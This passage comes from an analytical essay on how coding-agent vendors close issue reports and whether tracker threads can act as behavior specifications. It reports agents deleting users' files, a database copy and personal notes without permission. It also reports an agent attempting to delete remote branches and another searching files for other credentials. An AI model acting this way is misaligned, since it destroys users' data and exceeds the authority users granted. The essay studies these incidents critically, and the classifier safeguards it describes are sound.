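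Anthropic's supply of computing power may have mattered as well. That April, the company announced an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google, and more thinking by default is easier to offer when more capacity is expected. In May, Orosz (2026) was still asking in *The Pulse* whether a shortage had driven Anthropic's treatment of developers.

All of these pressures were building in the same few weeks, so the public record can't show how much each contributed. The speed of the reversal suggests that the issue was not the only cause. On April 6, Cherny spoke only of testing a high default for Teams and Enterprise customers, and Anthropic dates its reversal to April 7. Anthropic has not said whether it decided overnight or was already preparing the change when Cherny defended the old default.

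## What closing an issue does and does not decide

Anthropic closed issue #42796 as "completed" while defending the default criticized in the issue, then dropped that default a day later. The closure was a poor guide to what the company thought of the behavior. Many closures are even less informative because nobody judged the behavior at all.

Six common grounds for closing an issue differ in what somebody has decided:

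| Ground | What somebody has decided | What this implies about the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The vendor has changed something in response | The vendor accepts that it was a fault, or at least worth changing |
| Intended | The vendor stands by the behavior | The vendor rejects the complaint |
| Declined | The vendor won't do the work | Depends on why, since the vendor may agree that it is a fault |
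| Duplicate | Another issue covers the same problem | Nothing, until someone rules on the other issue |
| Stale | Nobody has been active on the issue for a set time | Nothing |
| Missing information | The vendor can't investigate yet | Nothing |

Declined reports are easy to misread because GitHub's "not planned" covers both behavior the vendor defends and behavior it agrees is wrong but won't fix now. A vendor may agree that an agent shouldn't delete protected folders and still decide not to retrain its model this year to prevent it.

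### What "wontfix" meant in ordinary software

Researchers have studied the grounds for closing issues mostly through GitHub's "wontfix" label, which looks like a clear refusal. For *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019), Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo read 667 closed issues with this label or a variant, from 97 projects written mostly in C#. In 358 of them (53.7%), developers said that the requested feature or improvement was unnecessary or already existed. Another 16% or so proposed changes that developers mostly considered irrelevant.

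Only 63 issues (9.4%) concerned real bugs that the developers had decided not to fix, usually because a fix was impossible or would take too much work, or because the bug wasn't critical. In about 12 of those 63, the developers said they would fix the bug in future, despite the "wontfix" label.

A further 143 issues (21.4%) did not report a bug in the current program. Some came from a user's configuration, and others were duplicates or described problems that a newer version had solved. Developers described 10.8% of the whole sample simply as "not a bug". This category is the closest to intended behavior, although a developer can say that a program is working correctly even if nobody chose what it does. Among issues opened as bug reports, the share was 33.5%.

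The issues took a median of about 43 days to close, but some very slow cases raised the average to 153 days. Mistaken bug reports closed fastest, with a median of 16 days. People with some role in the project opened 57% of the issues in the sample, so it is an imperfect baseline for trackers where most reporters are customers.

Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, cast a wider net. They collected 44,376 wontfix issues from GitHub projects with at least 10,000 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark), and read a random sample of 400 along with all 1,611 comments. About 30% of the 3,132 projects used the label. The researchers found eight reasons for it:

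| Reason | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 25% | Nobody engaged with the issue |
| User-specific | 15% | The problem came from the user's own machine, settings or mistake |
| Workaround | 14% | The user could get the result another way |
| Unsupported | 11% | The change was infeasible, too difficult or not worth the complexity |
| External project | 10% | The fault or request belonged to other software |
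| No interest | 9% | Maintainers or the community didn't want it |
| Duplicate | 8% | Another issue, a later version or work in progress covered it |
| Not English | 7% | The report was in another language |

Only "unsupported" and "no interest" are clear refusals on the merits, and together they make up about a fifth of the sample. The largest group had no discussion. Bots may have labeled some of those issues, but Curtis and colleagues did not count bots separately. Every report in a language other than English got the label promptly and without a reply, which does not show whether its author had found a fault.

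None of the eight categories is "intended behavior". Some issues closed for that reason may be counted under "no interest", which includes requests that don't fit the project's mission, or under "user-specific", which includes user errors. Others may be silent closures by maintainers who knew the behavior was deliberate and didn't bother to explain.

The researchers attribute 65% of the closures to factors within the submitter's control, including the quarter that had no discussion. This seems too hard on submitters. A vague report can discourage replies, but a report may also go unanswered because the maintainer has no time to read it.

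### The Claude Code closures

*Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) has the most detailed figures for a coding agent. azkore, a GitHub user, asked the questions, and Claude gathered the data and wrote the analysis. By March 14, 2026, about 13 months after the Claude Code repository opened, users had filed 32,769 issues, of which 26,792 were closed.

Some labels on this tracker start a countdown. Anthropic keeps most of the time limits in a single file, and the table combines them with azkore's counts:

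| Label | Closed issues | Share of closures | When the bot closes the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 10,069 | 37.6% | 3 days after a notice listing similar issues |
| Autoclose | 5,502 | 20.5% | 14 days after the label |
| Stale | 3,147 | 11.7% | 14 days after the label, which itself follows 14 days without activity |
| Invalid | 918 | 3.4% | 3 days after the label |
| Needs info | 15 | 0.1% | 7 days after the label |
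| Needs repro (steps to reproduce the problem) | 11 | Under 0.1% | 7 days after the label |

"Invalid" here means only that the issue doesn't appear to be about Claude Code. The counts in the last two rows are surprisingly small. Anthropic's bots closed thousands of issues for inactivity but almost none because the user had failed to supply something specific.

azkore's analysis estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of all closures. The lower figure counts only the duplicate and stale labels, which come to 13,216 issues, or 49.3%. The higher one adds the autoclose and invalid labels and subtracts about 604 issues that carried more than one label, for a total of 19,032, or 71%. That leaves between 7,760 and 13,576 closures by other means, such as a maintainer's decision, a code change or the reporter's own click.

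Claude estimated the share from labels, because checking who had closed each of the 26,792 issues would have exceeded GitHub's limit on automated requests in one session. But a person can also close an issue that has one of these labels, and Anthropic's duplicate notice includes a request that reporters do so if they agree with it. The true share could therefore be below 49%. Claude considered the higher end more likely, because bots had both labeled and closed the autoclose issues it spot-checked.

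Who closed these issues matters less for settling norms, because none of the four labels is a judgment about the behavior, even when a person applies it. If the labels are mostly accurate, any rulings on behavior must be among the 7,760 closed issues without any of these labels, or 29% of closures. Many of those will concern crashes, display faults and feature requests, so the number of rulings on agent behavior must be much smaller.

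Nobody seems to have published a newer breakdown for Claude Code, or a comparable one for Codex or Gemini CLI. There is some evidence that the volume of new issues has stayed steady. *Permission for this action was denied by the Claude Code auto mode* (claudehowto, 2026), a troubleshooting post, cites issue #89911 on September 20. Issue #42796 dates from April 2, so the numbering advanced by about 1,900 a week between those dates. Pull requests share the same numbering, but this rate is close to the average of 2,003 new issues a week that azkore reported in March.

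Anthropic records timeouts in a way that makes them look like decisions. When a countdown runs out, its script closes the issue as "not planned" and posts a comment that begins "Closing for now" and asks the user to open a new issue if the problem is still relevant. The comment makes it clear that the question is still open, but a search for issues closed as "not planned" returns the timeouts together with the real refusals.

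### How an unfixed fault comes round again

Suppose the user who lost the measurements files a report on a tracker with these rules. A model compares it with earlier issues and posts a list of possible duplicates, none of them fixed. If the user doesn't object within three days, a bot closes the report. A week later, another bot locks the thread, so the user can't add to it. The next month, the agent deletes another folder. The user files a new report, the model matches it with the locked one, and another three-day period begins.

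azkore's analysis calls this the "lock-close-duplicate cycle". It spreads the evidence of a recurring fault over many threads, each of which looks minor. Anthropic's script spares issues with at least ten thumbs-up from closure for inactivity, but twelve reports of the same fault with nine each would have 108 between them and no protection. An issue that Anthropic has assigned to somebody also escapes the stale label. Reporters have no control over that.

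The analysis gives the example of a bug in the /rename command, which lets users title a session. Claude Code saved the title in the session's file, but the menu for resuming sessions read only the last part of that file, so after a few more exchanges the title was too far back for the menu to find. Users filed at least 12 issues about this and related faults from January 8, and by mid-March the bots or other people had closed seven of them, four as duplicates and one as stale.

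Users had worked out the cause and suggested several repairs. One user reported on February 23 that a new version had fixed the bug, but that another, released about three hours later, had brought it back. No known Anthropic employee commented on any of the 12 issues, though one replied on a related issue that he would raise the reports with the team. The bug was still there on March 14.

This case shows that seven issues could be closed without the fault being fixed, and it is reasonable to suspect the same of other faults. It doesn't show how often reports complete the cycle. Five of the 12 issues were still open, including the main one, and engineers may have been working on the bug without saying so publicly. The bug was also in the harness, so users could trace it by inspecting the program. With a conduct report, they would have had more trouble establishing that two incidents had the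 same cause.

A duplicate bot faces that difficulty too, since it works from what users wrote. *Error* (claudehowto, 2026) describes two closed Claude Code issues with an identical error message. In one, typing "1" to choose an option sent feedback to Anthropic instead. In the other, four agents had used up a session's allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. According to the post, the shared message need not mean a shared cause. Two reports of a deleted folder may also read almost the same, even though one model ignored an instruction and the other never received it. If a bot merges them, engineers may repair one fault and think they have fixed both.

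Other projects have adopted similar rules. OrcaSlicer, a program that prepares designs for 3D printing, has a script that closes an issue three days after a duplicate notice if nobody has commented since and the author hasn't given the notice a thumbs-down. The script names the first issue listed as the original without checking whether that issue is still open. An issue could therefore be closed as a duplicate of one that is already closed, leaving no open report of the fault. The script's closing comment suggests reopening the issue if the match is wrong, but an ordinary reporter doesn't have permission to do so.

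For a time, replying didn't protect a Claude Code issue from closure either. The bot checked only when it had applied a label such as "stale", not whether anyone had commented since. It closed issue #11792, for example, even though users had answered the warning. Anthropic fixed this in #26360, a number that suggests a date around mid-February 2026. The triage bot now removes the stale and autoclose labels when a person comments, and the closing script checks again for human comments before closing an issue. Anthropic also extended the ten-thumbs-up exemption from feature requests to all issues.

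A slightly earlier change had added a comment explaining each label and its deadline. Before that, reporters saw only the label and then, days later, the closure. The repairs came about a month before azkore's count. Some of the thousands of "inactive" issues in that count therefore probably had active users, and others probably had users who didn't know anyone was waiting for them.

### Volume, and what automatic closing costs

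Maintainers automate mainly because they have more reports than they can read. At 2,003 new issues a week, five minutes on each would take 167 hours, or the full working week of about four people, before anyone had reproduced or fixed a bug. Many reports are also true duplicates. If forty people describe the same crash, engineers need one good thread about it, and a bot can find the other thirty-nine faster than they can.

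Locking also has a practical defence. In *Lock inactive closed issues*, a workflow from another open-source project, the maintainers say it is easier for them to respond to a new issue with a fresh example than to continue an old discussion. A new comment on a two-year-old thread may concern a different version and a different cause. The maintainers lock closed threads after two weeks without activity, but they allow only humans, not their bot, to close anything.

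Some of the objections are much older than coding agents. In *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, a developer complained on the forum of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, that the project closed issues after three months of inactivity even when a second person had reproduced the bug. The developer accepts that the Rails team has too many issues, but thinks closing them hides an overload that should be visible. Closing issues may also create more work, because people who can't find the old report file a new one.

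Two weeks without a comment on a report about an agent's conduct are weak evidence that the problem has gone away. A bug that stops a program from starting will keep attracting comments until someone repairs it, but a user whose agent deleted a folder has typically restored it or given up on it within two weeks, and has nothing to add. A longer limit, such as the 60 days the coding agent OpenCode allows, helps somewhat, but a bot that only counts days can't determine whether the behavior has changed.

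Users also object to the lack of human judgment. gentic.news' *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (2026) quotes one user's complaint in issue #30407: "Your bot apparently closes everything with no oversight". "Everything" is an exaggeration, given the exemptions, but not a large one by azkore's figures.

Better matching may not satisfy them. In *I let the AI close duplicate GitHub issues*, a developer describes a triage agent that closed duplicates only when its confidence was above 0.95. The agent still made mistakes, one of which led to an argument in a public thread, and the developer went back to closing duplicates personally. *Add duplicate bot effectiveness tracking (w/github project)*, from the team behind the Zed code editor, sets up a workflow to measure how well the editor's duplicate bot performs.

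### Agents that investigate before closing

A newer kind of bot examines the code before it recommends closing anything. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses one called ClawSweeper. According to Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day*, ClawSweeper runs up to 50 copies of Codex at once, each spending at most ten minutes on an issue or pull request. The project had a backlog of about 5,000 issues and more than 4,000 pull requests.

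For each item, the bot writes a public report with its decision and the evidence. It may recommend closure on seven grounds:

- the current code already includes the feature;
- the problem no longer occurs in the current code;
- the request belongs in an add-on;
- another item duplicates or replaces it;
- the request is specific, but nobody could carry it out in this repository;
- the text is too incoherent to act on;
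- the item has been inactive for over 60 days and lacks the information needed to check it.

ClawSweeper's documentation adds that resemblance to other issues alone is not enough to close an issue. This is a much higher standard than a three-day countdown. The list also omits "intended behavior", so the bot has no explicit authority to tell users that the behavior they complained about is correct.

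The second ground would still be risky for conduct reports. A crash that no longer happens under the same conditions has probably been fixed, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of twenty will pass a single retest 95% of the time. Machine Heart also gives no figures on how many of the 4,000 closures were mistaken. The bot never closes items that the maintainers opened, so its mistakes don't affect their own reports.

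The team behind Next.js, another framework for building websites, had tried closing issues for inactivity and was disappointed with the results. From January 2025, its bot marked issues as stale after two years without activity, a limit later reduced to 18 months. In *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, Hernanz (2026) admits that the team "closed some reports we should have kept". The limits were too crude even though they were some forty to fifty times as long as Claude Code's 14 days.

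In August 2026 the team used an agent to investigate all 2,244 issues in the backlog. For each one, the agent read the discussion and searched for related code changes. If necessary, it tried to reproduce the bug in the version where the user found it and in current ones. Then it looked for evidence against its own conclusion. An investigation took half an hour on average, and as many as 200 ran at once. The agent could not close or comment on anything, and the team told it to ignore any instructions in the text of an issue, in case somebody had planted them. Maintainers read the evidence behind every recommendation before closing issues.

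By September 4 the project had closed 1,462 issues, a few of them outside the review, and the backlog had fallen below 1,000. The agent gave each closed issue a main reason:

| Reason | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behavior | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

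Over half of these closures (780) were based on a finding that the fault had already been fixed or that the program was working as expected. For Claude Code, the comparable share is very unlikely to exceed 29%. The projects were in very different situations, with one clearing out old issues and the other handling 13 months of new ones. But the figures suggest that users can learn more from a closure if a person or a tool investigates the issue first.

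Hernanz reports that only three of the 1,462 issues were reopened, and concludes that most of the decisions were right. They probably were, given how carefully the team worked, but the low reopening rate is weak evidence of that. Reporters had 14 days to object, and that period hadn't ended for anything closed after August 21. Many of the issues were years old, and the people who filed them may have stopped using Next.js or ignored the notification. The team had already learned not to treat silence on an open issue as a sign that it was irrelevant, and the same caution applies to silence after a closure.

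The rule for reopening is still an improvement. Anyone who opened an eligible issue, or commented before it closed, can reopen it within two weeks by replying with a reason, without a maintainer's approval. A user who thinks a bot has misread a conduct report could keep the original thread, with its comments and reactions, instead of starting a new one.

Anthropic probably could not copy the whole procedure. Next.js receives about 36 reports a week, roughly a fiftieth of what Claude Code receives. Agents could handle the research, since 2,000 half-hour investigations would take five hours with 200 running in parallel. But a maintainer who then spent two minutes reading each result would need 67 hours a week, and two minutes is a short time to decide whether an agent should have deleted somebody's data.

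The Next.js team has since begun closing some issues without a human reader. If the first agent's confidence is at least 80 out of 100, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the issue open. If both favor closing it, the second agent picks the reason and writes the comment, and an automated step closes the issue. The team started with a limit of 25 closures a week.

Hernanz doesn't say that only people can call something "expected behavior," so a bot may now be able to tell a user that the program is supposed to do what they are complaining about. For a web framework, the bot can often cite documentation or the code change that introduced the behavior, but for a coding agent, there may be no record that anyone decided what it should do in the situation the user describes. A bot that closed such a report as expected behavior would be making that decision itself, and the user couldn't tell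 from the closure that the vendor had never considered the question.

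## Whether the records can serve as a distributed specification

A user who reads "expected behavior" under a complaint about a deleted file may find no document that records this expectation or who set it, but the vendor's staff have replied to many earlier complaints about deleted files. If those replies together form a set of rules, the tracker is a distributed specification, meaning a description of required behavior spread over many separate records.

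To serve as one, the records would have to:

- give a rule, and not only an account of what happened once;
- cover new cases that nobody has reported yet;
- carry the authority of someone entitled to set the rule;
- stay consistent, so that two records don't give opposite answers;
- stay current as the product changes;
- be findable by a person who needs the answer.

Vendors' documents also fall short on some of these criteria, so it is fairer to compare the records with those documents than with a perfect specification.

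### Why threads might be enough

Many software projects have never had a formal specification. In *Understanding the Requirements for Developing Open Source Software Systems* (2002), Scacchi compared how four open-source software communities arrive at requirements, the statements of what a program should do. Scacchi found these requirements in eight kinds of informal record, including discussion threads, in contrast to the standard textbook practice of writing them down before programming starts.

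It is reasonable to look for an agent's requirements in a tracker. In open-source communities, though, people who argued about a feature could often go on to write it, and anyone could then read in the code what they had settled. Users who argue with OpenAI about what Codex may delete can't write the change themselves, because the company accepts no outside code, and no one can read the outcome of the argument in the model itself.

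Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) go further in *Case Repositories*, proposing to guide AI systems partly with a collection of precedents, much as judges in common-law countries reason from earlier decisions. The precedents would complement a written constitution, the general principles that some developers use to train a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, precedents are attractive because people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree about the principle behind it.

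Feng and colleagues tried the method on requests for legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts identified facts that would change what an AI system should answer, such as whether a game company has users who are minors. A language model then wrote variations on each question by changing one of these facts. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful various answers would be.

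A tracker supplies only the raw material for this process, the equivalent of the Reddit questions. Feng and colleagues want a complete entry to contain both a case and a judgment, but most closures on Claude Code's tracker contain no ruling on behavior. They also warn that a case missing key details may make a weak precedent, and conduct reports often lack such details.

A thread that contains a judgment could be very useful to someone with a similar complaint. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that people can challenge a decision based on precedent by arguing that their own case is different or that the earlier case was wrongly decided. It also asks who should be responsible for developing case law for AI. On a vendor's tracker, the job usually falls to whichever employee replies.

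### A rule on file deletion from four Cursor threads

Cursor's forum is a good place to test this because its staff answer many complaints about deleted files. Four threads from late 2025 to mid-2026 show what a reader could learn.

In the bug report *Cursor may occasionally delete files without permission*, the user wrote only "It happens occasionally" under "Steps to Reproduce." Cursor's staff apologized, recommended the File-Deletion Protection setting, and advised the user to keep files under version control. The forum software closed the topic 22 days after the last reply.

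In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, IAmX (2025) reported asking the agent whether any changes were no longer needed and could be deleted. The agent treated the question as permission and deleted a 16 MB copy of a database. Staff asked which settings were on, noted that an AI can misinterpret instructions, and suggested making the agent always ask before it runs anything and turning on the setting that protects against deletion. They did not say whether the agent should have treated the question as an order.

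In March 2026, the user in *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?* found that a Cursor agent would delete files outside the workspace, the project folders open in the editor. The user had read in the documentation that agents could read files anywhere but write only in the workspace, and asked whether Cursor intended this behavior. Staff called it "a confirmed bug". A setting called External-File Protection restricted writing outside the workspace, but the program didn't check it before deleting files. Cursor later fixed this in an update.

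The worst loss occurred in July 2026. The user in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* had asked the agent to rename two repositories and package some files for release. The agent ran a script it had written in an earlier session. The script emptied its output folder before copying anything into it, and by default that folder was where the user kept personal notes. Cursor's checks look for recognizable delete commands and don't inspect what a script will do when it runs. Staff called this "a known limitation" and couldn't give a date for a fix.

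A careful reader could derive this rule from the replies:

1. The agent may delete files in the workspace without asking.
2. If the user has turned on File-Deletion Protection, the agent must ask before it deletes any file.
3. Outside the workspace, the agent must respect External-File Protection when it deletes, as it must when it writes.
4. Neither setting stops a deletion inside a script, so the user has to check scripts before the agent runs them.

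The third part is the best supported, because staff said plainly that the program was wrong. They could say this because the documentation already described the correct behavior, so the clearest ruling in the four threads applied a written rule rather than creating one.

The first part is only an inference, because no one at Cursor wrote that agents may delete files in the workspace without asking. Staff recommended an optional protection, which implies that the agent can delete files when the protection is off. But offering a protection doesn't mean permitting what it prevents, and staff also apologized for a deletion.

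The fourth part describes how the product worked in July 2026. Staff said they were working on more reliable checks, so they seem to regard the gap as a weakness in the second part rather than a deliberate exception.

Several questions about what the agent should do remain undecided:

- Does a question count as permission? IAmX thought not, and staff implied that the agent had made a mistake, but they stated no rule.
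- Does an instruction to delete a file replace the confirmation? In the March thread, one commenter asked why anybody would expect a prompt after telling the agent to delete something. Staff had called the behavior a bug even though the user's test began with such an instruction, which suggests that the prompt was still necessary. Nobody answered the commenter directly.
- Do some files deserve more care? IAmX wanted the agent to warn users about backups. Staff didn't respond to that suggestion.
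- What should an agent do after deleting something by mistake? In July, the agent cloned a repository to replace the lost folder, which made the recovery look successful although the private notes had never been in the repository. Staff agreed that cloning couldn't bring the notes back, but didn't say how an agent should handle a recovery.

The rule is also unclear about the deleted measurements, where the project's instruction file protected a folder inside the workspace. The first part of the rule appears to allow the deletion if the protection setting is off. Cursor's staff would very probably not say the deletion was allowed, but they never had to consider the question because none of the four users had told the agent to leave the file alone.

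### What happens when the reader looks further

Other threads on the same forum add qualifications to the rule and make it less certain. In September 2025, staff wrote in *An option to prevent cursor being allowed to delete at random* that External-File Protection covered the agent's delete tool but not commands typed in a terminal. Six months later, staff confirmed that deletions outside the workspace ignored the setting. An update may have broken the check in the meantime, or the earlier reply may have been wrong. A user who found only the earlier thread would have relied on a protection that did not work.

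In *Critical incident*, an agent left the repository and deleted the user's Documents folder. Staff explained that External-File Protection didn't apply to terminal commands such as rm, which deletes files. They added that a sandbox limits what such commands can reach on macOS, but that Windows had no equivalent. The third part of the rule therefore applies only to some ways of deleting a file, and the danger from the others depends on the user's operating system.

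The second part needs an exception too. In March 2026, staff said that with File-Deletion Protection on, the agent would ask before deleting "any file". In May, *[BUG] Three confirmed agent safety failures* (2026) reported that an agent had deleted a file while the setting was on. Staff replied that the setting worked for agents on the user's own computer but not for Cloud Agents, which run on remote machines. A separate protection, which an administrator could turn on for a whole team, did apply to some of the cloud agents' commands.

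That thread also shows why a reply from the company may not be enough to establish a rule. Cursor's support staff had apparently told the user that there was no way to run a custom check before each of the agent's commands, and the user built several workarounds. A different employee then explained on the forum that the feature already existed. Both replies came from Cursor, and the user could not have known beforehand which was right.

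Even a correct answer can be hard to find. A thread from July 2025 contains a warning that PowerShell commands could get past the deletion setting, and a complaint that the setting was visible only after the user had turned on Auto-Run, the mode in which the agent can run commands without asking. But the thread is titled *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, which few people looking for a rule on deletion would think to search for. In *Critical incident*, an employee listed three related threads by hand. This helps a little, because readers can see that the problem has happened to others, but it depends on the employee remembering those threads.

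Old answers also stay on the forum after they stop being true. Staff announced the March 2026 fix as part of "a recent Cursor update" without giving a version number. Nobody can add a correction to the thread that closed automatically after 22 days, so its advice to use File-Deletion Protection will remain there with no mention of scripts or cloud agents. The setting's location is also given there as a Chat tab, while later replies place it under Agents.

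A reader of the eight threads learns a good deal about when Cursor's harness would stop a deletion, but much less about when the agent should refrain from one the harness would allow. Staff mostly answered complaints about the agent's judgment by describing the available settings. That is often the most helpful reply for a user who has just lost a file, but it adds little to a specification of how the agent should behave.

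### What bug records leave out

A thread with a clear reply may still misrepresent what the vendor decided. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, tested how far researchers can trust such records by tracing the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft. They started with each bug's database entry, then read emails and other documents, and finally interviewed the people involved, 26 in total. They kept a separate history for each level of evidence to see what the interviews added.

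The database entries were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all of them. For one bug, an automated reading of the entry would have found 17 events, while the full investigation found 220. Even after the researchers added every email, meeting request and design document they could find, the written history left out important details in nine cases.

Many of these omissions wouldn't matter to someone looking for a rule. A reader who wants to know whether an agent may delete a file doesn't need the names of everybody who worked on an earlier report. They do need the decision and the reason for it, which were also sometimes wrong or missing. For example, Microsoft's staff closed one bug as "Won't Fix" when they should have closed it as "By Design", so a reader could think the company was tolerating a fault when it had chosen the behavior.

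Another bug did say "By Design", but its entry didn't link to a document describing the design. At the time, the team discussed bugs in daily meetings and spent a minute or less on most of them. The researchers had to interview people to learn why the team had decided against a fix. A user who later treated that closure as Microsoft's policy would have been putting a lot of weight on a very quick decision.

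Aranda and Venolia also surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to resolve. One in ten said the recorded resolution was inaccurate, and about a quarter said the root cause in the record was incomplete, inaccurate or missing. Only 110 of the 1,500 people they contacted replied, so these figures are rough. An error rate of 10% might be acceptable in a count of thousands of bugs, but it is more troubling for someone who wants to settle an argument by citing one thread.

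The study covers a single company and suggests that the problem may be smaller in open-source projects, where people communicate mostly in writing. Coding agents' trackers probably resemble Microsoft's database more than an open-source mailing list in this respect. Anyone can read them, but when an employee writes that "the team is aware" of an issue, the team's discussion normally takes place somewhere else. Greg Wilson, who reviewed the study in 2021, now checks whether researchers who mine such data have considered what it failed to capture. People who derive rules from tracker threads have the same reason to be careful.

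### The rules that vendors write down

Written rules also have gaps. Cursor's *Agent Security* page on guardrails says that agents can modify most workspace files without approval but need approval for terminal commands by default. It doesn't mention deletion, so someone who counts deleting a file as modifying it could cite the page to support the first part of the rule. Cursor also describes the modes that let commands run without approval as "best-effort guardrails", which fits what its staff said about scripts.

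The vendors' documents vary greatly in how specific they are:

| Requirement | Cursor's threads | OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | Claude Code's permission documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a rule | Mostly by inference | Principles for the model to weigh | Lists of blocked and allowed actions |
| Cover new cases | Only those close to a reported one | Almost any case, but loosely | Many cases, with a model judging how the rules apply |
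| Carry authority | One employee's reply | The company's | The company's, with room for users' own rules |
| Stay consistent | Replies conflict | Some rules for settling conflicts | A fixed order of decisions |
| Stay current | Old replies remain unchanged | Dated versions | Many rules give a software version |
| Be findable | Depends on the search terms | One document each | One long and complicated page |

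In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow instructions from users and developers, except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safer answer, and to reduce the impact of mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. OpenAI calls the ranking of instructions the Chain of Command. The same framework covers incomplete instructions, where an agent has to fill in details while being careful about what it changes in the real world.

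IAmX's question about files that "can be deleted" is an example of an incomplete instruction. The Model Spec gives a model some reason to answer with a list and leave the files alone. But two people could read the same principles and disagree about whether deleting a database copy that looks unnecessary is a serious enough side effect to require asking first.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is similarly broad. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic may add more specific guidelines, for instance on how Claude should use tools, but these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. That gives Anthropic a way to resolve a contradiction between two of its rules, whereas nobody has said which of two conflicting replies on Cursor's forum takes priority.

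Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's permission modes is much more concrete. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic lists more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, including "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session". Users can approve a blocked action only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

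These rules would probably have saved IAmX's database copy. Its file name contained a date in October, about two months before the agent deleted it, so it almost certainly existed before the session. IAmX's question named no file, so it would not have counted as approval. But in another mode, acceptEdits, Claude Code deletes files inside the working directory without asking or consulting the classifier.

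Anthropic's rule suits the case of the deleted Git history better than the rule kingarrrt proposed to Google. Kingarrrt's rule made an exception for the agent's own temporary files, which might have covered the renamed folder. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the files already existed, and the history inside the folder did. The classifier would still have to work out that the history was already there, but it can see the agent's earlier commands, including a command to rename a folder. It can also make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

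Anthropic relies on cases too, although most of them are private. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. After a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. A third agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching files for other credentials.

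For each example, Anthropic explains why the action went beyond what the user had authorized. Each example therefore pairs a situation with a judgment, which is close to what Feng and colleagues want in a case repository. The private log presumably contains many more cases, and Anthropic can investigate them far more thoroughly than an outsider can a GitHub issue. But users can't read that log, dispute a judgment in it or point out that it has no case like theirs.

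### When the vendor changes the rule

Anthropic's documentation also shows how quickly a precedent can go out of date. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative." On August 14, new sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans began starting in auto mode unless someone had already chosen another default. In version 2.1.283 and later, auto mode is the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

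The change affects how people should read old complaints. In June, a user with default settings could object that Claude Code had run a shell command without asking, and could cite Anthropic's own description of the default. By September, the same conduct could be what Anthropic intended. A reader couldn't tell this from the June thread unless someone had since added a comment, and a bot may have locked the thread by then.

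Anthropic gave its reasons for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many clicked without reading. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files, but the gap is still very large.

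Those figures don't show which expectation is right. Many developers want an agent to check with them before a critical change, but auto mode relies on the classifier to stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic can defend that as safer on average, but a user can still prefer to decide personally. The documentation at least describes the choice and explains how to return to manual approval.

The documentation also describes a weakness that would be hard to discover from the threads. If a user says "don't push" during a conversation, the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the harness compresses a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule to their settings. Users who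 rely on the tracker instead of the documentation may learn this only after an accident.

### Whether a thread has changed a written rule

None of the Cursor threads visibly led to a change in the documentation. In March 2026 the documentation was already correct, and Cursor changed the program to match it. In May, the user who had lost a file despite File-Deletion Protection asked Cursor to update its documentation while the problem remained unfixed. Staff acknowledged the gap but didn't say whether they would revise anything. The thread about the deleted notes ended with an internal report and advice to the user.

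Anthropic's record is similar. It reversed Claude Code's default effort level five days after a user filed issue #42796, but that was a product setting, and the company did not credit the issue. When it announced auto mode as the default, it cited experiments, usage data and customers' experience, but no tracker threads.

Bug reports can change documents, as happened with the misspelled Tomcat setting. Complaints about agents may have had similar effects that outsiders can't see. Anthropic attaches version numbers to many of Claude Code's permission rules, but it doesn't cite the issues or incidents that led to the rules.

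One of those rules blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. An engineer might have thought of this in advance, or Anthropic might have added the rule after an accident like the GPT-5.6 deletions, which also involved a variable. A reader can't tell whether the rule came from a public report, a private incident or another company's experience.

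If Anthropic listed an issue number next to the version number, users could look up the case behind a rule. Someone whose agent had deleted the wrong folder could then argue that their situation was different, or that Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson from the earlier case. The thread would contain the facts and objections, and the document would state the current rule.

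## Whether the records can serve as evaluation data

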